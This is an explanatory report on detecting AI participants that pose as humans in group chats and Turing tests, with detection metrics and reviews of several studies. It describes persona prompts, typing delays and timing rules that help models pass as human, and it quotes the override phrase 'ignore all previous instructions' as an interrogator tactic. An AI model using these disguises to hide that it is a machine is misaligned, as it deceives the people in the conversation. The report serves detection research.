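# Detecting AI systems that pose as humans in group conversations

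## What it means to detect an AI participant in a group chat

An AI participant is a language model that takes part in a conversation under a human-looking name without saying that it is a machine. A language model, such as the one behind ChatGPT, is a program that takes text and produces a likely continuation. Developers train it on an enormous amount of human writing and then tune it to follow instructions. Detecting an AI participant means working out which member of a group chat, discussion thread or online game is the AI, usually from only the text and timing of the messages. How hard it is to spot depends on how its developers set it up and on who is looking. Published detection scores are easy to misread because 60% correct can be close to useless in one experiment and impressive in another.

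Tests of this kind go back to Alan Turing's *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), which describes an "imitation game" in which an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a man and a woman in another room and has to work out which is which. The man tries to cause a mistake and the woman tries to help. Turing then asked what would happen if a machine took the man's part, and predicted that in about fifty years an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of getting it right after five minutes. In one of his sample exchanges, the respondent takes about 30 seconds to add two five-digit numbers and is out by 100, so the idea that a machine might pass by being slow and fallible was already in the original paper. Most modern Turing tests still rely on interrogation, but a group chat has no interrogator.

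### What the machine needs besides the model

A language model on its own cannot stay silent in a group chat, because it produces output every time it receives input. Nama, Mendi and colleagues (2026) point out in *When2Speak* that models are ordinarily trained as if a reply is always wanted, so they tend to interrupt in groups. They trained models to produce a special symbol that means they are saying nothing.

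Other developers leave the model unchanged and build software around it. *Time to Talk* (Eckhaus, Berger and Stanovsky, 2025) describes an agent (a model plus the software that lets it act) that plays the party game Mafia by text. The program repeatedly prompts the model with the chat so far to choose whether to wait or send a message. If it chooses to send, a second prompt has it write the message. The program then delays the message by one second per word, roughly the time a person would need to type it. Anything the other players post during the delay has no effect on the message, much as happens when a person is halfway through typing.

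Some systems vary this design. *SAUCE* (2024), a software package for simulated group discussions, also allows the reverse order, in which the model writes a message and a scheduler then decides whether to send it. The Mafia agent in *Hidden in Plain Text* (2026) has a separate prompt for voting. *Detecting AI Impostors* (Schumacher, Rajarajan and colleagues, 2026) adds a restyling step. In its game, DoppelBot, each middle-school student has an AI double in the chat, and the model first drafts a plain message ("No, I am the real Carlos") and then rewrites it in that student's style ("nah fam its me fr fr"). A simpler way to control style is a persona prompt, which tells the model to write as a particular kind of person, for example with slang, typing errors and short messages.

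An AI in a group chat has to decide when to speak as well as what to say, but speaking too soon is weak evidence that a participant is an AI. In *When Should AI Chime In?*, Wang, Yu and colleagues (2026) replayed real group chats turn by turn to 15 models, which chose when to insert a ready-made message. In 46.4% of cases, the models inserted the message before any member of the original group would have wanted it. Lay people doing the same task were too early 39.7% of the time. The models were tested as openly AI assistants, not as AIs posing as humans.

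### Why a group is different

*Evaluating Large Language Models Abilities for Addressee, Turn-change, and Next Speaker Prediction* (2026) notes that in a two-person chat it is obvious whom a message is for and who speaks next. In a group, several people might speak next. *Proactive Conversational Agents with Inner Thoughts* (2025) reports that programs that try to predict the next speaker in social conversation have often failed to beat a simple "repeat last" rule. This unpredictability makes it easier for a machine to hide. Someone who says nothing for five minutes in a two-person chat has probably left, but in a group of eight the others may not notice the silence.

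A group chat can leave participants very little text by which to judge one another. Eckhaus and colleagues ran Mafia games with about eight players and 122 messages each, or some 16 messages per human player. Those messages averaged about four words, so a player had perhaps seventy words by which to judge each of the others. The agent sent about ten messages a game.

Members of a group chat can compare notes. DoppelBot players easily recognise their own double, since it claims to be them, but have more trouble recognising other people's. Because voting a suspect out takes a majority, the game depends mostly on players pooling what they know. Schumacher and colleagues warn that majority voting may also produce herding, where players follow the group instead of judging for themselves, so agreement among players does not necessarily reflect independent judgments.

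### The cues

A stylometric cue is a measurable feature of wording, such as message length, vocabulary range or the frequency of function words ("the", "of", "and"). A common example is a member who writes complete, punctuated sentences in a chat where everyone else types fragments. In the Mafia games, the agent averaged 10.67 words per message and the humans 4.19, even though the agent's instructions asked for short, informal messages.

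A behavioural cue is a feature of how someone takes part, such as how often they speak, whom they answer and what they ignore. For example, a colleague might reply to every post and end each reply with a question. *AI-human hybrid conversations* (2026) reports a similar pattern in online discussions, where 68% of the contributions from an AI agent without a persona contained a question, compared with 54% from an agent with one.

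Timing cues include reply delay and the regularity of the gaps between posts. A careful paragraph that appears three seconds after a question is suspicious whatever its content. Developers know this, and Jannai, Meron and colleagues (2023), in *Human or Not?*, delayed the bots' replies in their two-person guessing game for that reason.

A shared-context cue comes from knowledge that the people present have and the model lacks. In a family chat, it might be what everyone ate on Sunday. One DoppelBot player typed "WHAT COLOR'S THE WALL?", which any student in the room could answer by looking up. Imitating slang better doesn't help a model answer a question like that. But the cue only works if the members share something outside the chat, and strangers on a forum often don't.

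The cues people use to identify an AI may not be the ones that distinguish it from a human. In *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction*, Yan, Jin and colleagues (2026) found that participants relied on response speed, fluency and how scripted a teammate seemed, all of which were only weakly related to whether the teammate was an AI. The same conversations contained enough information for a computer to classify the teammates accurately as human or AI.

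### The judges

Members of the chat are the obvious judges because they can ask questions and set traps, but they also have to attend to the chat's purpose. Outside readers of the transcript have plenty of time but can't ask anything. Two researchers who read the full DoppelBot transcripts and reached a consensus on their answers were correct about 92% of the time, compared with 79% to 87% for the students who were playing. The researchers already had experience with the game, so extra time may not be the only reason they did better.

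A classifier is a program trained to label a message or a participant as "human" or "AI". It learns from a large sample of correctly labelled examples, an advantage that no participant in the chat has. Other language models can also act as judges. In *Book your room in the Turing Hotel!*, Di Maio, Guidi and colleagues (2026) put people and models together in rooms of four for three minutes, then asked every participant, including the models, to name the humans.

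### Counting right and wrong answers

Suppose a judge considers 100 AI participants and 100 humans, one at a time, and labels each one AI or human. The judge labels 60 of the AI participants and 40 of the humans as AI. The hit rate is the share of AI participants labeled AI, here 60%. The false-alarm rate is the share of humans labeled AI, here 40%. Accuracy is the share of all labels that are correct, here 120 out of 200, or 60%.

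A hit rate means little by itself, since a judge who calls everybody AI scores 100%. Something close to this happens in practice. In *AI-human hybrid conversations*, 61% of respondents in the condition with no AI believed afterwards that somebody in their discussion had been an AI, compared with up to 66% in the other two conditions.

Signal detection theory, which psychologists first applied in studies of perception, separates how well a judge can tell two things apart from how ready the judge is to say "AI". Stanislaw and Todorov (1999), in *Calculation of signal detection theory measures*, give the standard account. Each participant leaves the judge with a stronger or weaker impression of being a machine, and the judge says "AI" when the impression passes some threshold. The impressions that AI participants make form one bell curve and those that humans make form another. Lowering the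 threshold raises hits and false alarms together. Sensitivity, written d′ ("d-prime"), is the distance between the peaks of the two curves in standard deviations:

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

Here z converts a proportion into a position on the standard normal curve. In the example, z(0.60) is 0.253 and z(0.40) is −0.253, so d′ is about 0.51. A d′ of 0 means the judge does no better than guessing. Stanislaw and Todorov illustrate a d′ of 2 with a hit rate of 93% and a false-alarm rate of 31%. d′ is independent of the judge's threshold only if both curves are normal and equally wide, which cannot be checked in a plain yes/no experiment.

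Many judges, especially classifiers, give a score instead of a yes or no. An analyst can plot the hit rate against the false-alarm rate at every possible threshold for that score. The area under the curve, or AUC, is the probability that a random AI participant scores as more AI-like than a random human. It is 0.5 for a judge who is guessing and 1 for a perfect one. Under the normal-curve assumptions, a d′ of 0.51 corresponds to an AUC of about 0.64.

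Computer scientists more often report precision, recall and F1. Recall is the hit rate under another name. Precision is the share of those called AI who really are AI, which is 60 out of 100 in the example. F1 combines the two:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

The table shows the judge from the example, the same judge with a lower threshold, and a judge who says "AI" every time.

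| | Example judge | Same judge, more suspicious | Says "AI" every time |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI participants called AI (of 100) | 60 | 78 | 100 |
| Humans called AI (of 100) | 40 | 60 | 100 |
| Accuracy | 60% | 59% | 50% |
| Precision | 0.60 | 0.57 | 0.50 |
| Recall | 0.60 | 0.78 | 1.00 |
| F1 | 0.60 | 0.66 | 0.67 |
| d′ | 0.51 | 0.52 | 0 |

The judge who says "AI" every time cannot tell AI from humans, yet has the best F1. F1 doesn't count humans correctly identified as human, so it needs to be reported with a false-alarm rate. Accuracy can also mislead when the two groups differ in size. *A guide to measuring expert performance in forensic pattern matching* (Robson, Searston and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a doctor who declares everyone healthy and is 99% accurate because the disease affects only 1% of people. Precision also changes with the base rate, which is the share of participants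 in a community who are AI.

Answers of "not sure" also complicate the hit rate. In the study by Yan and colleagues, participants identified 217 of 685 AI teammates as AI, a hit rate of 31.7%, but were unsure about another 110. Excluding those 110 raises the rate to 37.7%. Either rate is defensible, provided the figure it is compared with treats unsure answers the same way. Robson and colleagues advise researchers to record inconclusive answers separately.

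### What guessing would get

Chance level is the score expected from random guessing in a given design. For a yes/no judgment with equal numbers of humans and AI participants, it is 50%, so the judge in the example is ten percentage points above chance. For picking the one AI out of several candidates, it is one divided by the number of candidates, or about 14% with seven.

After each game of Mafia, the human players had to say which of the others was the agent, and 59.6% of them got it right. Each had about seven others to choose from, so they did roughly four times as well as guessing, although Eckhaus and colleagues present the result as players struggling to detect the agent. Players still failed to identify the agent about four times in ten, which may be what matters to somebody who wants to deploy one or keep one out.

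The same score would not be evidence of skill in DoppelBot, where three students played alongside three AI doubles. A student who votes at random among the other five players picks an AI 60% of the time. The students' first-day score of 79.3% should be compared with that baseline, which changes as the group votes players out.

Comparing a hit rate with 50% can also mislead, because it leaves out false alarms. Players in the study by Jannai and colleagues guessed correctly 60% of the time when facing a bot, which the paper describes as not much higher than chance. But the same players wrongly called a human a bot only 27% of the time. Together the two rates give a d′ of about 0.87, well above the 0.51 of the worked example, which has the same hit rate.

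Eckhaus and colleagues also trained a classifier on the Mafia chats, and it separated the agent's messages from the humans' with an F1 of 0.98. The gap between that score and the players' 59.6% doesn't measure how much better the classifier was, because the classifier sorted single messages while the players named one person per game.

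## The three-party Turing test and the effect of a persona prompt

The best-controlled evidence on how well people recognise a language model comes from Turing tests rather than group chats. In these tests the judge questions one or two partners for a few minutes, knows that a machine may be among them, and has no other task. Members of an ordinary group, who aren't looking for a machine, would probably do worse.

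### From two players to three

The largest early test was "Human or Not?", a two-person guessing game that Jannai and colleagues ran in 2023. According to *Who are you?* (2026), more than 1.5 million people played it, each chatting for two minutes with either another person or a model playing a character. They identified their partner correctly in 68% of games overall and in 60% of games against a bot. These figures are out of date because the models behind the bots are several generations old.

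*People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2024) reports a later, smaller, controlled experiment, which is also dated now. Its 500 participants came from Prolific, which pays people to take part in research. Some acted as human "witnesses", the Turing-test term for whoever is being questioned, and the rest were interrogators, who each questioned one witness for five minutes. Interrogators judged GPT-4 to be human in 54% of games, compared with 67% for real people and 22% for ELIZA, a 1960s chatbot that follows simple keyword rules.

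The paper's title is a little too strong. Interrogators judged GPT-4 to be human 54% of the time, which was not significantly different from 50%, but they judged real people to be human significantly more often. They correctly identified GPT-4 as an AI 46% of the time and mistook real people for an AI 33% of the time. This gives a d′ of about 0.34, which is poor but better than guessing. GPT-4 was prompted to play a terse young person who used slang and made spelling mistakes. The experiment didn't test GPT-4 without this persona, so it couldn't show how much the persona helped.

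In a three-party test, the interrogator talks to a human and a machine at the same time and has to say which is the human. The interrogator can no longer call everyone human, and random guessing is right 50% of the time. The interrogator can also compare the machine with a real person instead of an imagined one. This should make it harder for the machine to pass, and in earlier three-party tests with older models, interrogators identified the machine more than 90% of the time.

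### How Jones and Bergen ran the test

In *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, Jones and Bergen (2026) recruited 126 psychology undergraduates at UC San Diego for one study and 158 Prolific workers for another. Each person played eight rounds, four as the interrogator and four as the human witness. The interrogator saw two conversations side by side in what looked like a messaging app, and had up to five minutes before choosing which witness was human. Messages could not exceed 300 characters. They analysed 1,023 games, and the median conversation had only eight messages. These two studies first appeared in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (2025), and the 2026 version adds a third study with 15-minute games.

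The main models were OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and Meta's LLaMa-3.1-405B. Both were tested with and without a persona prompt. The baselines were ELIZA and GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model. Software delayed every AI message according to its length and the length of the previous message.

Even the prompt without a persona gave the model a lot of help. It said that the model was about to take part in a Turing test and that its goal was to convince the interrogator it was human. It also contained the rules of the game, a description of the interface, recent news, and facts that the human participants would know, such as what the study paid or which psychology courses were running.

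The persona prompt added a character and a way of writing. *Inverse Turing Bench* (Hager, Rathi and colleagues, 2026) reprints the version for the Prolific study. The model plays a 19-year-old who likes video games and internet culture, is a bit nerdy and introverted, and doesn't try very hard to convince anyone of anything. The character doesn't know much about the world and doesn't pretend to. The model should leave out apostrophes and full stops at the end of sentences, and usually write fewer than five words per message. It can use slang such as "fr" and "ngl", but not in every other word, and should ask questions back, but not every time. The prompt also includes a name, a city, the current top songs and an instruction to make an educated guess if the interrogator asks about the weather.

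### With and without the persona

The table shows how often interrogators picked the AI as the human. A rate above 50% means they picked the AI more often than the real person.

| AI witness | Undergraduates | Prolific workers | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 69% | 76% | 73% |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 28% | 42% | 36% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B with persona | 45% | 65% | 56% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B without persona | 26% | 47% | 38% |
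| GPT-4o without persona | 17% | 25% | 21% |
| ELIZA | 18% | 27% | 23% |

The persona doubled GPT-4.5's rate and added 18 percentage points to LLaMa's. Without it, GPT-4.5 did not do significantly better in either population than ELIZA, a program that follows keyword rules. Some interrogators chose ELIZA because it didn't behave as they expected an AI to, and one wrote, "I don't think AI would be so rude."

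This comparison is the cleanest available measure of how imitation instructions affect human judges, because only the instructions change while the model, judges, time limit and design stay the same. Comparing bots from different experiments mixes the effects of all these factors. Every interrogator faced both models with the persona and one of the two without it, so unusually gullible judges can't explain the gap. A general readiness to say "AI" can't explain it either, because each verdict is a choice between a machine and a person.

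Both prompts tell the model to pass as human, though, so the comparison measures only the effect of telling it how. The persona also combines short messages, slang, missing punctuation, modest knowledge and a relaxed manner, and the experiment can't separate their effects. It also changes the timing, since shorter messages have shorter delays. Jones and Bergen chose this prompt because it did best in an exploratory study of five prompts and seven models, so a hastily written persona prompt may have a much smaller effect.

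GPT-4.5's 73% is an odd result for a test of whether people can tell humans and machines apart. An interrogator who sees no difference picks the machine half the time. These interrogators did respond to a difference, but they read it backwards. When a judge chooses between two candidates, the formula for sensitivity is

d′ = √2 × z(share of correct choices)

For GPT-4.5, d′ falls from about 0.5 without the persona to about −0.9 with it. For LLaMa, it falls from about 0.4 to −0.2. To explain the drop, Jones and Bergen propose that interrogators compare each witness with their own idea of how humans and AIs behave, and a model can match that idea better than a real person does. They suggest that the human witnesses might have done as well as the models if they too had played an introverted 19-year-old who uses slang.

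In the third study, every game ran for a full 15 minutes instead of five. It had 205 Prolific participants and 396 games, with a median of 22 messages per conversation. GPT-5 replaced GPT-4.5, which OpenAI had withdrawn. With the same persona, interrogators chose GPT-5 as the human in 59% of games and LLaMa in 56%, while ELIZA fell to 17%. The drop from GPT-4.5's 76% to GPT-5's 59% may not be due to the extra time, because the model changed as well. LLaMa is the better comparison, and its rate among Prolific workers fell from 65% to 56%, which could be chance. The longer games did not include a version without the persona, so it is unknown whether the persona's advantage shrinks as a conversation goes on.

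It is also unclear whether a human has to write the persona. In UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, Bergen says that models can appear human but may be less able to work out what that takes. *Cultural Competence in Context* (2026) is some evidence against this. In this Finnish test, the researchers gave a model the description of the experiment that human participants received and asked it to write its own role prompt, and the model passed. Their only addition was to have each answer use about as many words as the human's. That gave the model a large advantage, because message length is one of the easiest stylometric cues to notice. The test was also small, with 36 games in total.

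### What interrogators asked, and what worked

In the five-minute studies, interrogators made small talk about the witness's day or job in 61% of games and asked about opinions, feelings or humour in 50%. They asked the witness outright whether it was human in 19% of games, and tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12%.

The approaches associated with the most accurate verdicts were rarely used. One was to type something strange, such as nonsense words or random keystrokes. Another was to try a "jailbreak", a message meant to override the model's instructions, such as "ignore all previous instructions". Questions about the weather and about human experiences were among the least useful. Models are trained on a great deal of text about experiences such as being in love, so they can answer questions about them at length.

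Advice of this sort goes out of date, and a strategy that worked on GPT-4 may not work on its successors. In the 2024 test, asking about human experiences was among the better strategies, and interrogators who used it were right 75% of the time. The two experiments differ in design as well as in models, so the change may not be entirely due to better models. These figures also don't show that a question caused a correct verdict, because skilled interrogators may simply be more likely to think of typing nonsense.

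The reasons interrogators gave for their verdicts most often concerned linguistic style (27%), such as a witness making a typing error, followed by the flow of the conversation (23%). A persona prompt can easily get a model to make typing errors. Verdicts were most accurate when they were based on how a witness handled questions ("Witness B always asks question back") or on a witness not knowing something that any AI should know. The persona prompt's rule about not always asking questions back is meant to suppress the first cue. The second is unexpected, because a lack of knowledge now suggests that a witness is human.

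Informality doesn't reliably indicate either a human or an AI. In the 2024 test, interrogators who judged a witness to be an AI usually said that the witness seemed to be forcing a persona, was too informal or lacked personality. They gave these reasons both when they mistook real people for AI and when they correctly identified models.

Neither self-reported knowledge of language models nor frequent chatbot use consistently predicted accuracy in any of the three studies. The undergraduates did better than the Prolific workers with almost every strategy. Jones and Bergen think this may be because the students shared a campus with the human witness and could ask about shared context, such as lunch spots or the latest slang. But the undergraduates still chose the best imitator, GPT-4.5 with the persona, over a fellow student in 69% of games.

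### Judges who only read

*GPT-4 is judged more human than humans* (Rathi, Taylor and colleagues, 2024) tested how much worse judges do when they can't ask questions. It used 500 transcripts from an earlier online Turing test, half of them with a human witness. *Who are you?* reports that in the earlier test, GPT-4 with its best prompt passed as human in 49.7% of games, compared with 66% for real people. In Rathi and colleagues' "displaced" test, 109 undergraduates each judged 50 of the transcripts. In their "inverted" test, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were the judges.

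The original interrogators had correctly judged 64.8% of these witnesses. The undergraduates correctly judged 48.6%, GPT-4 36.4% and GPT-3.5 31.4%. Chance accuracy was 50%.

The readers did worst on the most convincing GPT-4 witness, which they called human 78% of the time, compared with 58% for real people. For detecting AI, that is a hit rate of 22% and a false-alarm rate of 42%, or a d′ of about −0.57. Interrogators later also called GPT-4.5 human more often than they did real people.

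Differences other than reading the transcripts may explain some of the gap between readers and interrogators. The interrogators came to the game through social media, while the readers were psychology students earning course credit, who may have been bored by working through 50 transcripts. But boredom would presumably have made them worse at judging every kind of witness, and they were about as good as the interrogators at recognising humans and ELIZA, falling behind only on the GPT witnesses. The readers also couldn't see how long each reply took, so they couldn't use timing as a cue.

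Readers were less accurate on longer transcripts, probably because interrogators could end a game early and did so when a witness gave itself away. Readers improved slightly with practice, even though nobody told them whether they were right. Many first looked for formality and correct grammar, then switched to looking for misplaced slang and too much informality.

Newer models are better judges than GPT-4 was. Hager and colleagues gave them 557 pairs of transcripts from the three-party test, each with one human and one AI witness, and asked them to pick the human. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 was right 78% of the time and GPT-5.5 76%, compared with 55% for the interrogators who had held the conversations. GPTZero, a commercial AI detector, reached 89%. The transcripts therefore often contained enough evidence to identify the machine even when the interrogator had chosen wrongly. The newer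 models had an advantage because they came out after the models they were judging and may have seen similar output in training.

The persona prompt also misled the newer models. The table shows the share of pairs in which each judge correctly picked the human. The column without a persona includes ELIZA, which both newer models identified every time.

| Judge | AI witness without persona | AI witness with persona |
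|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 96% | 59% |
| GPT-5.5 | 93% | 58% |
| Original interrogators | 69% | 40% |

Opus lost 37 points and the human judges lost 29. GPTZero, which relies on how predictable the wording is, held steady, though its accuracy fell to 59% on ELIZA, which even the weakest human judges tend to catch. A good score on this benchmark may not carry over to other settings. *AI chatbots are so good at pretending to be human* (Agarwal, 2026) reports an experiment in which seven chatbots acting as judges identified only three AI participants across 98 tests. A result that low suggests that the judges accepted nearly everyone as human, which they couldn't do if they had to choose between two transcripts.

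### Reading along in a group chat

Members of a group chat mostly read. If eight people talk equally, each writes an eighth of the messages, and many of the rest are replies to someone else. So for most of an AI participant's messages, a member is more like a reader in the displaced test than an interrogator.

The comparison isn't exact. Group members can see when messages arrive and can ask questions, and those who know each other can draw on years of shared context. But the readers had transcripts in which someone was trying hard to expose the witness, while an AI participant in a chat about weekend plans has far fewer chances to give itself away. The readers also knew that some witnesses were machines, whereas members of an ordinary group may never consider that possibility.

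If one suspicious member does the questioning for everyone, the others may not be able to judge from the answers. In the displaced test, people who read the answers to someone else's questions did no better than guessing, and their verdicts matched the original interrogator's only 55% of the time. It might help if the questioner told the others what they had concluded and why. Against GPT-4.5 with the persona, however, that would mostly have spread the mistake, since the questioners judged the machine to be the human in 73% of games.

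## Agents that time their messages like people: the Mafia games and the HUMA facilitator

A persona prompt changes how an AI participant's messages read, but only indirectly affects when they arrive. Group chats have no assigned turns, so the software around the model has to choose a believable moment to send each message. Two experiments from 2025 put agents built for this into live groups, one in the party game Mafia and the other in a role-played online community with an AI facilitator, HUMA. People did no better than guessing at identifying the AI in the HUMA study and in the Mafia games with the larger of two models.

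### The game

At the start of a game of Mafia, each player is secretly assigned the role of mafia member or bystander. The mafia members know everyone's role, but the bystanders know only their own. During each day, all the players chat and then vote somebody out. At night, only the mafia members chat, and they choose a bystander to eliminate. The bystanders win if they vote out all the mafia, and the mafia win if they outnumber the bystanders.

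Eckhaus and colleagues ran Mafia as a text chat with 7 to 12 players, who got new character names for each game. The players knew that one of them was an AI agent but not which one. The researchers chose Mafia because bad timing can hurt a player, since both constant talk and total silence look suspicious. Their data support only the point about constant talk, as the player who talked most in a phase was the most likely to be voted out.

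The first version of the study, from June 2025, covered 21 games with 64 people. The agent ran on Llama-3.1-8B, a small Meta model with eight billion parameters. The version published that November added 12 games with the larger Llama-3.3-70B. This brought the total to 33 games, 93 people and 3,593 messages, of which the agents wrote 275. Both models date from 2024 and are far weaker than current ones. The dataset, LLMafia, is public and includes timestamps, votes and the prompts the agent received at each moment, so anyone can check the analysis or try another detector on the same games.

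### How the Mafia agent decides when to speak

The scheduler is the part of the agent that repeatedly prompts the model to decide whether to wait or send a message. Each prompt includes the character's name, personality and secret role, the rules, the current time and the timestamped chat so far.

The wording of the scheduler's prompt depends on how much the agent has already said. With n players left in the game, an equal share of the messages is 1/n. The agent gets a prompt to make itself heard if it is below that share, and a prompt to let the others talk if it is above. In an example from Eckhaus and colleagues, seven players are active and the agent has written two of the nine messages so far. Its share is 22%, above the equal share of 14%, so it gets the prompt to let the others talk. The equal share rises as players leave, so the agent can talk more later in the game, as the human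 survivors do.

If the model chooses to send, it gets a second prompt, the generator, with instructions to write one short sentence in the style of the latest messages, without punctuation or repetition. The program then applies its typing delay of one second per word. Eckhaus and colleagues also tried teaching the style with sample messages from past games, but they dropped the samples because the model started using the names of players from those games.

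Both prompts describe the model as a bot player with an outgoing personality who doesn't want everyone's eyes on it all the time. Neither includes an instruction to pass as a human. They encourage disguise much less than the persona prompts in the Turing tests, which gave the model a biography and instructions to convince an interrogator that it was human.

### Human pace, longer messages

The table compares the agents with the people they played against. The human column covers all 33 games.

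| Average per player | Humans | Agent with 8B model | Agent with 70B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Messages in a daytime phase | 4.23 | 4.28 | 2.95 |
| Standard deviation of that number | 3.11 | 2.50 | 1.21 |
| Words per message | 3.97 | 10.67 | 6.57 |
| Different words used in a game | 28.7 | 66.7 | 30.4 |
| Repeated messages in a game | 0.32 | 1.00 | 0 |

The smaller model sent messages about as often as a person did, but its messages were more than twice as long. The larger model's wording was much closer to a person's, but it wrote less than most people did.

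Eckhaus and colleagues also compared agents with humans on the time since someone else's last message and the time between a player's own messages. On both measures, the agents' distributions were close to the human ones, with slightly less spread. The talk-rate rule may partly explain why the agents varied less in how much they spoke, because it pulls quiet and talkative agents towards the same middle rate. People have no such rule, and some say almost nothing all game.

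The comparison of gaps between messages is limited evidence because each data point is one player's average gap over a whole game. Two players can both average 15 seconds even if one posts at steady intervals and the other posts in bursts. The games therefore show that the agents' average pace was human, but not whether their gaps varied as human gaps do. Statistical tests of posting regularity use the individual gaps, so they might still have identified the agents given enough messages.

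In one excerpt, the agent, playing as Peyton, accuses another player, and within half a minute several others ask whether Peyton is a bot. Peyton stays silent for 47 seconds while the others post 17 messages, and then insults one of the accusers, with spelling mistakes. Eckhaus and colleagues present this as adaptive timing, in which the agent stays quiet until attention moves on, but it could also be a failure to answer a direct question. Other players can't tell which it is, and silence doesn't stand out much in a game where people often dodge questions.

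### How often the players found it

In the games with the smaller model, players had a 59.6% success rate at naming the agent, about four times the chance level of roughly 15%. In the games with the larger model, only 14.86% of players found the agent, which is no better than guessing. Eckhaus and colleagues describe both results as players struggling to detect the agent, but only the result for the larger model fits that description.

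The 14.86% figure corresponds to 11 correct out of only 74 answers, which gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly 8% to 25% if the answers were independent. They probably weren't entirely independent, since players in the same game had read the same chat and heard each other's suspicions. But even the top of that interval is far below 59.6%, so the drop between the two models is real.

It is harder to tell how much of the drop is due to the better model. Eckhaus and colleagues didn't randomly assign players to the two models, and they first reported the larger model's games in the later version of the study. Players in the first 21 games played 2.25 games each on average and learned at the end of each game who the agent had been, so returning players could have recognised its habits. It is unclear how much such experience the players in the other 12 games had.

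The larger model also wrote less, which left less evidence for detecting it. It sent about five messages a game, totaling about 35 words, while the smaller one sent about ten messages and over 100 words. An agent that says little is harder to detect, however well it imitates people. Saying little is no disadvantage in a game with two-minute phases, but it would be strange behavior for an agent meant to influence the group.

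The players were busy working out who was in the mafia, but message length could have helped them spot the agent. Even the larger model wrote noticeably longer messages than most people. If average message lengths follow bell curves with the spreads that Eckhaus and colleagues report, a randomly chosen agent using that model would write longer messages than a randomly chosen human about 90% of the time. By the same estimate, a player who named whoever wrote the longest messages would have been right more than half the time.

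After learning which player was the agent, the players rated it from 1 to 5. The smaller model scored 2.63 for similarity to a human and 3.19 for timing, and the larger model scored 4.34 for both. Both agents used the same typing delay and talk-rate rule, so neither setting explains the larger model's higher timing score. The model makes the scheduler's decisions, and the larger one may have chosen better moments to send messages. Alternatively, players who had just learned that they were fooled may have given high marks for everything.

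### The classifier's score

Eckhaus and colleagues converted each Mafia message into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. They then built a classifier using linear discriminant analysis, which finds the weighted sum of those numbers that best separates the agent's messages from the humans'. The classifier's F1 score was 0.98 for the smaller model and 0.99 for the larger.

These scores may be much too high. A classifier with many features can memorise its training examples, so researchers usually test it on messages it hasn't seen. Neither version of the paper mentions such a test. Eckhaus and colleagues used the embedding model BGE-M3, which produces 1,024 numbers per text according to *Benchmarking Google Embeddings 2 against Open-Source Models for Multilingual Dense Retrieval* (2026). The games with the larger model contain only 1,035 messages. With about as many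 features as messages, a linear classifier can fit almost any set of labels, even random ones.

The other scores in the study look like memorisation too. The same method separated mafia members' messages from bystanders' with an F1 of 0.88 in the smaller model's games and 0.96 in the larger model's. For daytime against night-time messages, the F1 rose from 0.91 to 0.96. There is no obvious reason why a larger model behind one agent would make people's roles easier to identify from four-word messages. But the larger model's games have fewer than half as many messages, and a smaller set is easier to memorise.

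The F1 score is also ambiguous, because Eckhaus and colleagues don't say whether it is for finding humans, for finding agents, or an average. This matters because agents wrote about 8% of the messages in the first set and 6% in the second. A program that labels every message "human" would have an F1 of about 0.96 for finding humans and 0 for finding agents.

The agents' messages were probably distinguishable from human messages to some degree, since length alone is a good clue. But 0.98 isn't a reliable estimate of how well a classifier would do on a new game. Training on some of the games and testing on the rest would give a more reliable estimate, and the public dataset makes that easy.

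### HUMA, an agent that can be interrupted

The Mafia agent stops reading new messages once it starts "typing". In the excerpt with Peyton, somebody posted about every three seconds, so a ten-word message would have appeared three or four messages after the one it was responding to. A person can see new messages arrive while typing and delete a half-written reply.

Jacniacki and Carmona Serrat (2025) describe a similar agent in *Humanlike Multi-user Agent (HUMA)*. HUMA acts as a facilitator, or community manager, who welcomes people, gives advice and keeps the conversation going. It reacts to events, such as a new message, an emoji reaction or a sign that somebody has started typing, instead of checking the chat in a loop. Each event sets off three stages.

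The first stage is the router, which picks one of 20 strategies, such as asking a question, bridging two people's views or keeping silent. A language model gives each strategy a score A between 0 and 1 for how well it fits the conversation. The program adds a score T, which penalises strategies that the agent has used recently:

T = min(1, k ÷ N)

Here k is the number of steps since the agent last used the strategy, and N is the number of strategies. The router picks the strategy with the highest A + T. Suppose asking a question would fit very well (A = 0.9), but the agent asked one five steps ago. Its T is 5/20, or 0.25, for a total of 1.15. The router would instead pick a strategy that fits poorly (A = 0.3) but that the agent hasn't used lately (T = 1), because its total is 1.3. This should keep the agent from ending every message with a question, but also make its messages somewhat less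 relevant. Silence always has a T of 1, so the agent can stay quiet many times in a row.

In the second stage, the agent carries out the strategy by sending a message, replying to a particular message or adding a reaction. The software delays each message to simulate typing, and other members can see a typing indicator. If something happens in the chat during the delay, the agent stops and returns to the router with its notes and the unsent message. It can then finish the message, change it or drop it. Events that arrive earlier, while the model is still generating text, wait in a queue until it finishes.

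The last stage is reflection. After an uninterrupted action, the model writes one sentence about the conversation and its own recent behaviour. Its later prompts include that sentence to keep the agent consistent across messages.

### What the 97 participants could tell

Jacniacki and Carmona Serrat recruited 97 people through Prolific for four-person chats. The participants role-played members of an online community for users of Leonardo AI, an image generator. Each group had a newcomer, an experienced user, a sceptic and a community manager, who was either HUMA or another participant. Before the chat, participants wrote a backstory for their character and practised writing messages in that role. The chat lasted about ten minutes. A survey then asked how good the manager had been and, near the end, whether the manager was a human or an AI.

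Among the 56 people whose manager was HUMA, 55.4% called it an AI. Among those with a human manager, 46.7% called the manager human, so 53.3% called the manager an AI. Treating 55.4% as the hit rate and 53.3% as the false-alarm rate gives a d′ of about 0.05, which is practically zero.

The 46.7% figure for human managers matches 14 out of 30 people, and so does its published 95% interval of 30.2% to 63.9%. The paper lists 41 people in that condition, but no whole number out of 41 gives 46.7%. The number of usable written explanations, 86, also fits a group of 30, since it equals 56 plus 30. The other 11 people may have played the manager and had nobody to judge.

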